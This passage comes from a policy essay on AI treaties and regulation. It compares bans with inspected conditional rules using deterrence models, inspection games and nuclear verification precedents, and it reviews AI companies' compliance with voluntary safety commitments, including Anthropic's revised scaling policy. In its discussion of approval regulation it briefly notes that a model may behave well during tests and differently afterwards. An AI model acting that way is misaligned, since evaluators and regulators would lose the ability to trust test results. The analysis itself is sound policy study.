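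There is better evidence that the convention encouraged concealment. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union classified its biological programme even more highly than its nuclear one because the biological work was about to become illegal. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk, in what Wampler describes as the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological warfare programme. Soviet officials concealed the cause by blaming contaminated meat, which probably made it harder for doctors to treat people who had inhaled the spores.

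Still, the Soviet programme had been secret since a 1928 decree set it up. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons if an enemy used them first, and the civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion. The convention gave the Soviet Union another reason to hide work it was already hiding. The argument that a ban pushes an activity out of sight is much stronger where people would otherwise work openly, as many virologists do. Even there, a conditional rule that requires laboratories to register could make the activity more visible.

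The convention did give other countries a ground for complaint. The United States used it in 1980 to ask about Sverdlovsk, and got denials for more than a decade. President Boris Yeltsin ended the offensive programme after the Soviet Union dissolved, and in 1992 he admitted that it had violated the convention. As Gray would have expected, it took a political collapse to end a programme that the treaty couldn't stop. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

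### Rivals who might cheat on an AI treaty

Many opponents of an AI treaty expect China, or a secret project somewhere, to keep training while everyone else stops. The argument that a ban restrains only the honest is stronger for AI than it was for biological weapons. Nixon could tolerate Soviet cheating because the United States still had nuclear weapons. Countries that stopped training might have no such fallback if a secret AI project gave its owner a decisive military advantage.

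This assumes that the owner could control what it had built. Miotti denies that, and so does *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superintelligence would be suicide for the builder too, so a government that understood this would want to keep the treaty and help enforce it. The supplement suggests that people who expect cheating are instead imagining a gamble with a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power for the builder and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, which some government might take.

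The supplement compares this with North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea did build the weapons, and an AI treaty would have to prevent the building itself. The argument works only if leaders come to see creating a superintelligence as like starting a nuclear war. They may well see it as like acquiring a bomb, which many governments have thought worth the risk.

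Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some government might remain unconvinced, so they also want monitoring and a coalition willing to use force as a last resort. A treaty would help such a coalition because a government that objected to a rival's training run could point to a broken promise, and other signatories would have a reason to take its side. Without a treaty, the government would be objecting to something lawful that its own companies were probably doing.

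It's also unclear that racing would protect the honest side. If the main danger is losing control of an AI, an American company that keeps training does not make a Chinese company's system safer, and it adds a risk of its own. Racing would help if the American company's AI could defend people against the Chinese one, or if the main danger were domination by a rival that kept its AI under control. The argument that rivals will cheat on a treaty is the most serious of the four for AI, but its supporters have to show both that a cheat could get dangerously far ahead before anyone noticed and that a race would leave the honest side safer than a treaty with some violators. Whether a cheat could get that far ahead unnoticed depends on how well monitors can find secret projects.

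Even if the Chinese government wanted to comply, it might fail to control its own companies. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from Miotti's organisation Control AI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, which national regulators would enforce with "adequate independence" from politicians. Chinese regulators lack this independence, and they leave much daily enforcement to local officials, whose superiors reward them for growth and investment. If a province's best-known company were an AI developer, as iFlytek is in Anhui, local officials would have good reason to delay an inspection or make a safety report look better.

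Local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly protected their industries under a national clean-air plan that ran from 2013 to 2017, by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Because the rule began to work once outsiders checked, the episode is a better argument against letting a province inspect its own companies than for having no rule. China already accepts international inspectors in its civil nuclear industry, where they work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party.

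The national leadership might also comply only for as long as it had to. China now risks losing its foreign supply of advanced chips if it breaks a treaty, but that risk will matter less once Chinese factories can make enough of their own. Chinese negotiators could raise the same worry about the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. But the United States withdrew openly and under the treaty's own terms, which gave Russia a warning that a secret violation would not have.

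### Labels instead of bans

Even a rule that everyone obeyed would have drawbacks. Inspectors need salaries, companies fear for their trade secrets, and people lose any benefits of the forbidden activity. In 2001 the Bush administration refused to sign a protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. It doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and it worried about confidential business information and its own defensive research. It was objecting to the inspections rather than to the ban itself, which had no inspectors and imposed little burden.

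When compliance is low, a rule prevents less harm, but it also sacrifices less of whatever benefit the activity has, because violators carry on with it. The cost of administering the rule does not fall, and it may rise as inspectors pursue violators. A widely ignored rule can therefore waste money even if it does no other damage.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *The "Would Have Banned" Label*, proposed a way to avoid some of these drawbacks. Regulators ban many products, such as unapproved drugs, because they consider them too low in quality or too dangerous for the buyer. Hanson would forbid such bans and let regulators attach a warning label instead, perhaps a skull and crossbones or the word "BAD". The label would mean that regulators would have banned the product if the law had let them, and a small educational campaign would make sure everyone understood this.

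A label from wise regulators gives buyers the same information as a ban, so a rational buyer should be no worse off. People can ignore the label if the regulators are foolish, and the worst the regulators can do is waste their budget. A label also avoids much of the false assurance that worries critics of bans, because it doesn't suggest that the product has gone away. Sellers would have less reason to sell in secret, although some might still hide a product to escape the label.

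Some people defend bans because they think buyers are irrational. Hanson asked them to describe the mistakes they expect in enough detail to test. He also doubted that irrational voters would support bans by regulators whose labels they wouldn't believe. That doubt seems a little hasty. People often vote for limits on their own future behaviour because they know they will be tempted, and a smoker who ignores every warning on the packet may still be glad of a ban.

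Hanson limited his proposal to products that do no substantial harm to third parties. Someone who buys a labelled medicine has accepted the risk, but a label doesn't protect people who live near a virus laboratory or people who might die if a company lost control of its AI. For smaller harms to others, Hanson suggested extra legal liability, so that a court might presume the driver of a labelled car to be more at fault in an accident. This would work for accidents that a company or its insurer could pay for, but it would do little to discourage a company from risking human extinction, because no one would be left to enforce the liability.

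The argument from cost and liberty is strongest where people bear the risks they take. Gain-of-function research and AI training also put others at risk, so supporters of the argument need to show that the money and freedom lost to a rule outweigh the harm it would prevent at the compliance rate it would achieve. A low rate makes that easier to show, but if the possible harm is large enough, even a rule that is often broken could be worth having.

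## The case for conditional rules backed by inspection

People who favour inspection can accept nearly everything that opponents of a rule say about cheats. They think distrust is the ordinary reason for having checks, not a reason to give up on the rule. Shops count the money in the till even though most cashiers are honest. On this view, someone who predicts that developers will break an AI agreement still has to show that inspectors couldn't solve that problem.

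### Designing rules for knaves

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a classic statement of this view in his 1740s essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest, and should make it in the knave's interest to serve the public. Otherwise people's liberties would depend on the good will of their rulers, which Hume considered no security at all.

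Hume thought political rules should assume that everyone is a knave, though he found it strange that this maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact". He explained it by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains people acting alone, but a party member can count on the party's approval for anything that helps it, and soon learns to despise opponents' complaints. Hume was thinking of parliaments, but AI companies and governments are groups too. An engineer who would never cheat a friend might help an employer hide a training run, especially if everyone in the office thought a rival was doing the same.

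Hume's main example also suggests a remedy. The House of Commons could have used its control of the government's money to strip the Crown of its powers one by one. Hume argued that it held back because the Crown had so many well-paid offices to give out that most members would have personally lost by weakening it. A check on an organisation can therefore work through the interests of the individuals in it. A rule for AI companies might do this by rewarding employees who report violations.

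James Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds in 1788. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to check the government. He thought elections were the main control on those in power, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted officials in each branch to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, and to depend on those branches as little as possible for their appointments and pay.

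Madison's approach suggests that hostility between the parties damages a treaty less than Colin Gray thought. The United States and China each already have a strong motive to look for the other's violations, so the treaty's designers don't have to create one. But Madison required means as well as motive. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States had strong reason to suspect the Soviet Union but no right to inspect its laboratories. Madison also wanted a government to control itself as well as the governed, and a treaty's designers similarly have to control inspectors who might lie or spy.

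### When cheating pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker supplied a way to work out how much checking is enough, which neither Hume nor Madison had done. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. In his model, offenders have much the same basic motives as anyone else but face different gains and losses.

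Suppose a party gains *g* if it cheats and nobody notices, but ends up worse off by *L* than if it had complied if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *p*. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, while complying is worth zero. Cheating is worse than complying when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, the threshold is 1/5. A company that could save $1 million by skipping a required test, and would lose $4 million if inspectors found out, should comply as long as the chance of detection is above 20 percent. Inspection can therefore support such a rule even if it misses many violations, and people who dismiss a rule for that reason are often asking for more detection than deterrence needs.

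If *g* is 99 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 99/100. Even a 98 percent chance of detection would leave cheating worthwhile.

A decisive lead in AI resembles the second case because winning it could both raise *g* and lower *L*. The winner might gain military dominance or control of much of the world economy. It could then probably ignore sanctions, and might be able to deter harsher responses. Ordinary crime is different because robbing a bank doesn't give the robber power over the police. With a gain of 99, the other parties would need a penalty of 396 to bring the threshold back down to 20 percent, and they may have nothing that severe short of war.

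The threshold may be lower in practice. A cheat can't be sure that a secret training run will produce a decisive lead. If the chance is one in ten and the run is otherwise worthless, *g* falls from 99 to 9.9, although the threshold falls only to about 91 percent. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill its builder would see *g* as negative and wouldn't need to be deterred. The amount of inspection an AI treaty requires therefore depends heavily on what governments think they would gain by cheating.

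Detection also has to come early. Stopping a training run halfway leaves the cheat with only an unfinished model after spending a lot of money, but if inspectors discover the run afterwards, the cheat already has the finished model. For a rule about training, *p* should therefore count only the violations that inspectors catch while other parties can still respond.

All this applies to a ban as well. A company planning a secret training run would weigh the gain against the penalty in the same way whether the law forbade all large runs or only unlicensed ones.

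Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the chance of conviction affected crime more than the size of the punishment did, and that none of the prominent theories explained why. In the simple calculation above, a large enough penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. If that view is right, a severe but unlikely penalty deters real offenders less than the calculation implies, which is a reason to fund inspectors before writing harsher laws.

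### Finding false records

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, but they can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's records is false and an inspector checks *n* of them. The chance that any one checked record is true is 1 − *f*, so the chance that all *n* are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability that the inspector finds at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1 percent of the records are false and the inspector checks 300, 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding a false record.

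A sample of 300 works about as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand, so sampling a large system takes relatively little work. Raising the probability of detection to 99 percent takes only 459 checks, so the demanding threshold for a decisive lead might seem achievable.

A 95 percent chance of detection is harder to reach if the cheat needs to falsify only a few records. If one record in a thousand is false, 300 checks find a false one only 26 percent of the time, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. A well-designed rule should therefore force a serious cheat to falsify many records. Requiring hourly records from every chip would do this for a large training run, and proposals for sampling AI workloads depend on something similar.

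The formula also assumes that an inspector who checks a false record will recognise it as false. If the inspector recognises only half of the false records checked, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. The formula further assumes that the false records are among those the inspector can choose from. If a cheat has a one in ten chance of keeping the whole operation out of the records, *p* cannot exceed 90 percent, however many records the inspector reads.

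False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly flags a true record 1 percent of the time, 300 checks on an honest company will produce at least one alarm about 95 percent of the time. If the parties to a treaty treated every alarm as a violation, they would accuse nearly everybody. Inspectors need a slower, more careful second test for flagged records, and the parties need to expect some alarms without assuming a violation.

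Combining several sources of evidence can make up for the weakness of each. If seven independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret project, at least one would detect it more than 99 percent of the time. Real methods aren't fully independent, because a state that disguises a building from satellites will probably disguise its electricity use too. Still, falsifying several kinds of evidence consistently is harder than falsifying one.

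The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, compares what a state reports with what the agency's inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports and scientific papers (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Operators of nuclear facilities must list the type, quantity, form and location of all their nuclear material, and the agency checks these lists against physical measurements to see whether any material is missing.

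Krawec proposes a similar inventory of the chips and other hardware in AI data centres. She considers the idea sound but not very feasible now, because no international body has the power to demand one. She is more hopeful about a shared database of public information on AI development, which independent researchers could set up without any government's consent.

### The inspection game

Becker's approach assumes that an offender can take the chance of detection as given. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that this is a mistake. A driver deciding whether to speed can't take the chance of being caught as given, because the police have little reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. The chance of rain, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. Tsebelis called the mistake the "Robinson Crusoe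 fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

A small game shows why this matters. Suppose the inspector loses 1 by inspecting, which always catches and stops a violation, and loses 10 if a violation goes unnoticed. The inspected party gains 1 from an unnoticed violation and loses 4 if caught. In each cell of the table, the first number is the party's result and the second is the inspector's.

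| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |
| Party complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always checked, the party would comply and the checks would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the party would start to violate and the inspector would have to resume checking. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the inspector chooses at random whether to check and the party chooses at random whether to comply.

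It lies at the point where each side is indifferent between its two options. Checking lowers the inspector's expected payoff by 1, and staying away lowers it by 10 times the chance of a violation, so the inspector is indifferent when that chance is 10 percent. The party is indifferent when the chance of inspection is *g*/(*g* + *L*), which is 20 percent.

If the party's loss rises from 4 to 9, it still violates 10 percent of the time, because the inspector's costs haven't changed, but the rate of inspection falls from 20 to 10 percent. Tsebelis proved that this holds generally in games of this form. Heavier penalties may reduce violations at first, but the inspector then notices the improvement and relaxes, and violations return to their old level. Rewards for good behaviour have the same result. Lowering the cost of inspection does reduce violations in this example. If a check cost 0.5 instead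 of 1, the party would violate only 5 percent of the time.

Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being free to inspect less. In 1966 Michael Maschler considered an inspector who commits to a random schedule in advance and reveals the probability of a visit but not the dates. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains that the inspected party then obeys the rule for as long as any inspections remain.

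In the example above, suppose the inspector announces a 21 percent chance of a visit in every period and sticks to it. On average, the party now loses slightly more than it gains by violating, so it complies every time. Violations fall from 10 percent to zero, and the inspector's average cost falls from 1 to 0.21. Heavier penalties also become useful again. If the party would lose 9 when caught, the inspector can announce an 11 percent chance and still get full compliance for about half the cost.

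The promise to inspect is hard to keep because every visit to a party that always complies looks like a waste. A legislature could help by funding the inspectorate for several years at a time, and a treaty could require a minimum number of visits. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) concluded in the survey *Inspection games* that this kind of commitment applies naturally to inspection. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure leads the inspected party to comply even when false alarms are possible.

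A fixed quota of visits creates a different problem, because the party can count them. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over two months, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 4. A visit in the first month leaves the party free to cheat in the second, so under von Stengel's formula the inspector uses it in the first month only one time in six. Cheating in the first month is then worth 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 4, or 1/6, the same as waiting and cheating in the second month only if the visit is already over.

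The party still gains an advantage, because it sometimes knows that no more inspectors are coming. A treaty could avoid this by giving each month its own chance of a visit, so that the party never knows which visit is the last. Governments that dislike foreign inspectors will probably prefer a fixed maximum, but they should expect it to deter less.

### How much certainty is enough

No inspection system catches everything. Arms control commonly treats verification as adequate if it can catch violations large enough to matter in time for the other parties to respond. Nuclear safeguards follow this standard: *Trust, but P(verify)* (Ankit Panda and James McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agency can therefore tolerate small discrepancies, as long as they don't add up to a significant quantity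 over time.

For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity might be enough computing power to train a model beyond the agreed limit. "Timely" would depend on how long the training takes and how quickly governments can act. Suppose a forbidden run takes ten weeks, inspectors have a 25 percent chance of noticing it each week, and the other parties need four weeks to respond. The inspectors would have about a 94 percent chance of noticing the run before it ended, but only about an 82 percent chance of noticing it in the first six weeks, while there was still time to respond. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, similarly warns that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

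Engineers can estimate these probabilities, but they can't decide which ones are good enough. Daley illustrates this with the talks on banning all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from the seismologists. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

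The number of inspections could still have mattered. If seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous events in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find at least one test about 28 percent of the time, and seven would find one about 55 percent of the time. Three visits would be enough for a government that thought a cheater would gain 1 by escaping detection and lose 4 if caught. A government that thought the gain and loss were equal would need seven. These figures are invented, and real inspectors would visit the most suspicious sites first. But two governments could agree on every fact about earthquakes and still want different numbers of inspections because they disagreed about how much a secret test was worth.

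Politicians can also exploit the doubt that remains. A country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but how well this worked would depend on the geology, the construction and any other traces left behind. Daley, drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, says that opponents of a test ban could stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. He expects similar arguments about limits on AI training and suggests that the parties agree in advance which methods of cheating to test and have independent groups repeat the tests.

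Panda and McKeon also argue that good verification requires governments to avoid planning for the worst case. There will always be gaps in the evidence, so a government that assumes a rival is exploiting every one will never find any treaty adequate. They accept that governments find it hard to ignore the worst possibilities when a technology is very dangerous, and they point out that fear of a Soviet first strike never really left American planning.

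Their warning is harder to apply to a decisive AI lead than to a few extra missiles. If one missed violation could decide the contest, it is reasonable to plan for one. But rejecting an imperfect treaty doesn't remove that risk, because the rival can then train openly. An inspection system that caught 80 percent of secret training runs might not deter a determined cheat, but it might still make the government safer than having no system, provided officials didn't treat a lack of reported violations as proof that there were none.

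Some agreements could work with less certainty because they require less of each country. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Each could continue developing AI but would be less likely to take the other by surprise. He thinks this would appeal to both countries only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expected to win outright would have no reason to warn its rivals.

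Checks of this kind have attracted some interest in both the US and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each side more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. It adds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Panda and McKeon think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and expect the same for AI.

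### Rules that are hard to inspect

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an inspector can recognise a violation. This is reasonable for a rule such as "train no model with more than 10^26 operations", but many proposed rules for AI would require a developer to show that its model is safe. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals to regulate advanced AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Under this system, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a company has to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

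Approval regulation works for medicines partly because the regulator can identify the product, which is a particular molecule. The regulator also knows which companies make drugs and can usually tell when they are running trials. Researchers have studied the most likely harms, such as liver damage, for decades and can measure how often they occur. New drugs are also difficult to sell in secret because insurers and doctors deal mostly in approved ones.

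Carpenter and Ezell think that AI meets these conditions poorly. A developer can change a model's behaviour with a little further training, or by connecting it to other software, so it isn't clear when a modified model counts as a new product. Nobody has a well-established measure of catastrophic risk. Testers look mainly for dangers they have already imagined, just as the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. An AI model, unlike an unapproved drug sitting on a shelf, may be dangerous before its release because someone could steal it.

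Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further studies after approval. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. This supports the suspicion that companies neglect conditions once they have approval, and suggests that an AI regulator should require as much as possible beforehand.

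The FDA also has a source of leverage that an AI regulator might lose. Drug companies make much of their profit from new products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will soon judge their next one. In the deterrence condition, future approvals make *L* large. An AI regulator would have the same leverage over a company that expected to release a new model every few months for many years, but not over a company that thought its next model would put it permanently ahead, or over a government project that didn't need to sell anything.

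This is a strong objection to relying on safety tests, but a weaker one to inspection in general. Inspectors can check whether a developer stayed below a limit on computing power without knowing how dangerous the resulting model is. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that the largest training runs could be big enough for the companies supplying the computing power to notice. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

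Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA's approval system took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but companies did not need approval before selling a drug until the 1930s and did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Each step drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics, and often followed a public scandal. AI regulators could start with reporting requirements and add stricter conditions as researchers learn to measure the risks.

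But this kind of learning depends on surviving the mistakes, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. A regulator can withdraw a drug that damages people's livers and write a better rule for the next one. If the first serious failure of an AI rule could be irreversible, inspectors would need a reliable test for a harm they had not yet seen. Until they have one, a developer's compliance with the required tests is weak evidence that its model is safe, even if it carried them out honestly.

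## How well AI developers have kept to rules, and which answer that favours

Neither a conditional rule nor a ban works unless people comply, by taking the precautions in the first case and by stopping in the second. There is now some evidence about how AI developers behave when asked to do either, and a simple model helps to show which parts of that evidence matter.

### A model of the choice

Suppose each developer's work is worth *B* to the world, careless work also does harm *H* on average, and careful work does no harm. Under a conditional rule, everyone works and a share *q* of developers take the precautions, so the average result per developer is *B* − (1 − *q*)*H*. Under a ban, a share *v* of developers defy it and work carelessly while the rest stop, so the average result is *v*(*B* − *H*).

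The ban does better when (1 − *q* − *v*)*H* is greater than (1 − *v*)*B*. This requires *v* to be below 1 − *q*, meaning that fewer developers would defy the ban than would ignore the precautions. The harm must also outweigh the useful work that law-abiding developers give up, so *H*/*B* must exceed (1 − *v*)/(1 − *q* − *v*).

If 70 of 100 developers would follow the precautions and 10 would defy a ban, the ban does better than the conditional rule only when the harm (*H*) is more than 4.5 times the benefit (*B*). If *B* is 1 and *H* is 2, the conditional rule produces a total of 40 and the ban produces −10. If *H* is 10, the totals are −200 and −90. If 30 developers would defy the ban, as many as would ignore the precautions, the ban can never do better, because it stops all the careful work and prevents none of the careless work.

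The table gives the ratio of harm to benefit above which a ban does better.

| | 5% defy a ban | 10% defy a ban | 30% defy a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% take precautions | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 70% take precautions | 3.8 | 4.5 | never |
| 85% take precautions | 9.5 | 18 | never |

If 10 percent of developers would defy a ban, and inspectors raised compliance with the precautions from 70 to 85 percent, the harm needed to justify a ban would be four times as large. But if the harm is human extinction, *H*/*B* is so large that only the first condition matters, and a ban is better whenever *v* is below 1 − *q*, meaning that fewer developers would defy the ban than would ignore the precautions.

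Some developers would take precautions without any rule. If their share is *u*, a conditional rule beats no rule when (*q* − *u*)*H* is greater than the rule's cost per developer. For example, if *H* is 5 and the rule raises the share of developers who take precautions from 60 to 70 percent, it beats no rule at any cost below 0.5.

The model leaves out the cost of enforcing a ban, and it treats everyone who defies one as careless, although some might be careful to avoid attention. It treats developers as equal and independent, whereas a few companies dominate frontier AI and watch each other closely. With six companies, a single defector already makes *v* 17 percent. The model also adds up harms, which suits industrial accidents better than a catastrophe that can happen only once.

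The comparison depends most on the assumption that careful work is harmless. If precautions don't work at all, the conditional rule produces *B* − *H* per developer and the ban produces *v*(*B* − *H*). The ban is then better whenever *H* exceeds *B*, whatever the compliance rate. Compliance records therefore can't settle an argument with someone like Miotti, who doubts that any precautions would work.

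Anyone applying the model to AI has to guess *v*, because developers have not yet been subject to a ban on large training runs. There is more evidence about *q*, though most of it comes from voluntary promises.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

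Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

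The 53 percent figure is based on public evidence, so it isn't a compliance rate. A zero means that the researchers found no such evidence, and the companies had promised to publish it only in the commitment on public reporting. Some scores may also be too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make models that produced any. Meta got credit on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

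The scores for particular commitments are more revealing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed 20.8.) Companies have a good reason to say little about security, since details could help a thief. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think the others could have disclosed more.

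The companies that matter most for an agreement on training did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. With *q* at 0.74 and *v* at 0.1, a ban would be the better choice only if the harm were almost six times the benefit. But using 74 percent as *q* treats a missing document as a missing precaution, and counts a failure to secure a model the same as a failure to run an educational programme. The White House set up no way of monitoring the commitments, so nobody has a better figure from the companies' own records.

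At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Anthropic already had one, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. On that count, at least four signatories still had none a year after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, so a company could evidently keep its Seoul promise by publishing a fairly weak framework.

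### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can change a rule it sets for itself. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the work got ahead of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

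A footnote contained an escape clause, which in the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

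In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also thought that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

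An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains what remains of the promise. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic hasn't matched them. Neither promise covers the race people worry about most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

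Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which is better than secretly breaking the promise, but the result is much the same for anyone who had relied on it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. Even before the change, these two fairly sympathetic analysts had thought an actual pause unlikely, although pausing was the most demanding promise in the policy.

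Anthropic has made smaller changes, both loosening and tightening its rules. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard has to stop. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Williams and Freund also note that the February rewrite left the existing safeguards in place.

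If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, *q* depends on whether compliance is checked. A company that will take costly precautions only if its rivals do the same will keep a rule when everybody can see that it is working, but will break one that nobody checks. That favours a checked rule over an unchecked promise or no rule, though outsiders can't test Anthropic's sincerity until a checked rule exists.

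Anthropic has since shown some restraint without one. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Neither of the promises in the appendix obviously required it.

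This deserves as much weight as the dropped promise, since a leading company voluntarily accepted a setback. But the setback may be small. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept one lasting a year.

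### The August risk report

When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It published reports in February and August 2026, roughly on schedule. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Under Anthropic's policy, further duties apply if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes from automating research. These duties include an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report.

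Anthropic was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, read this version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

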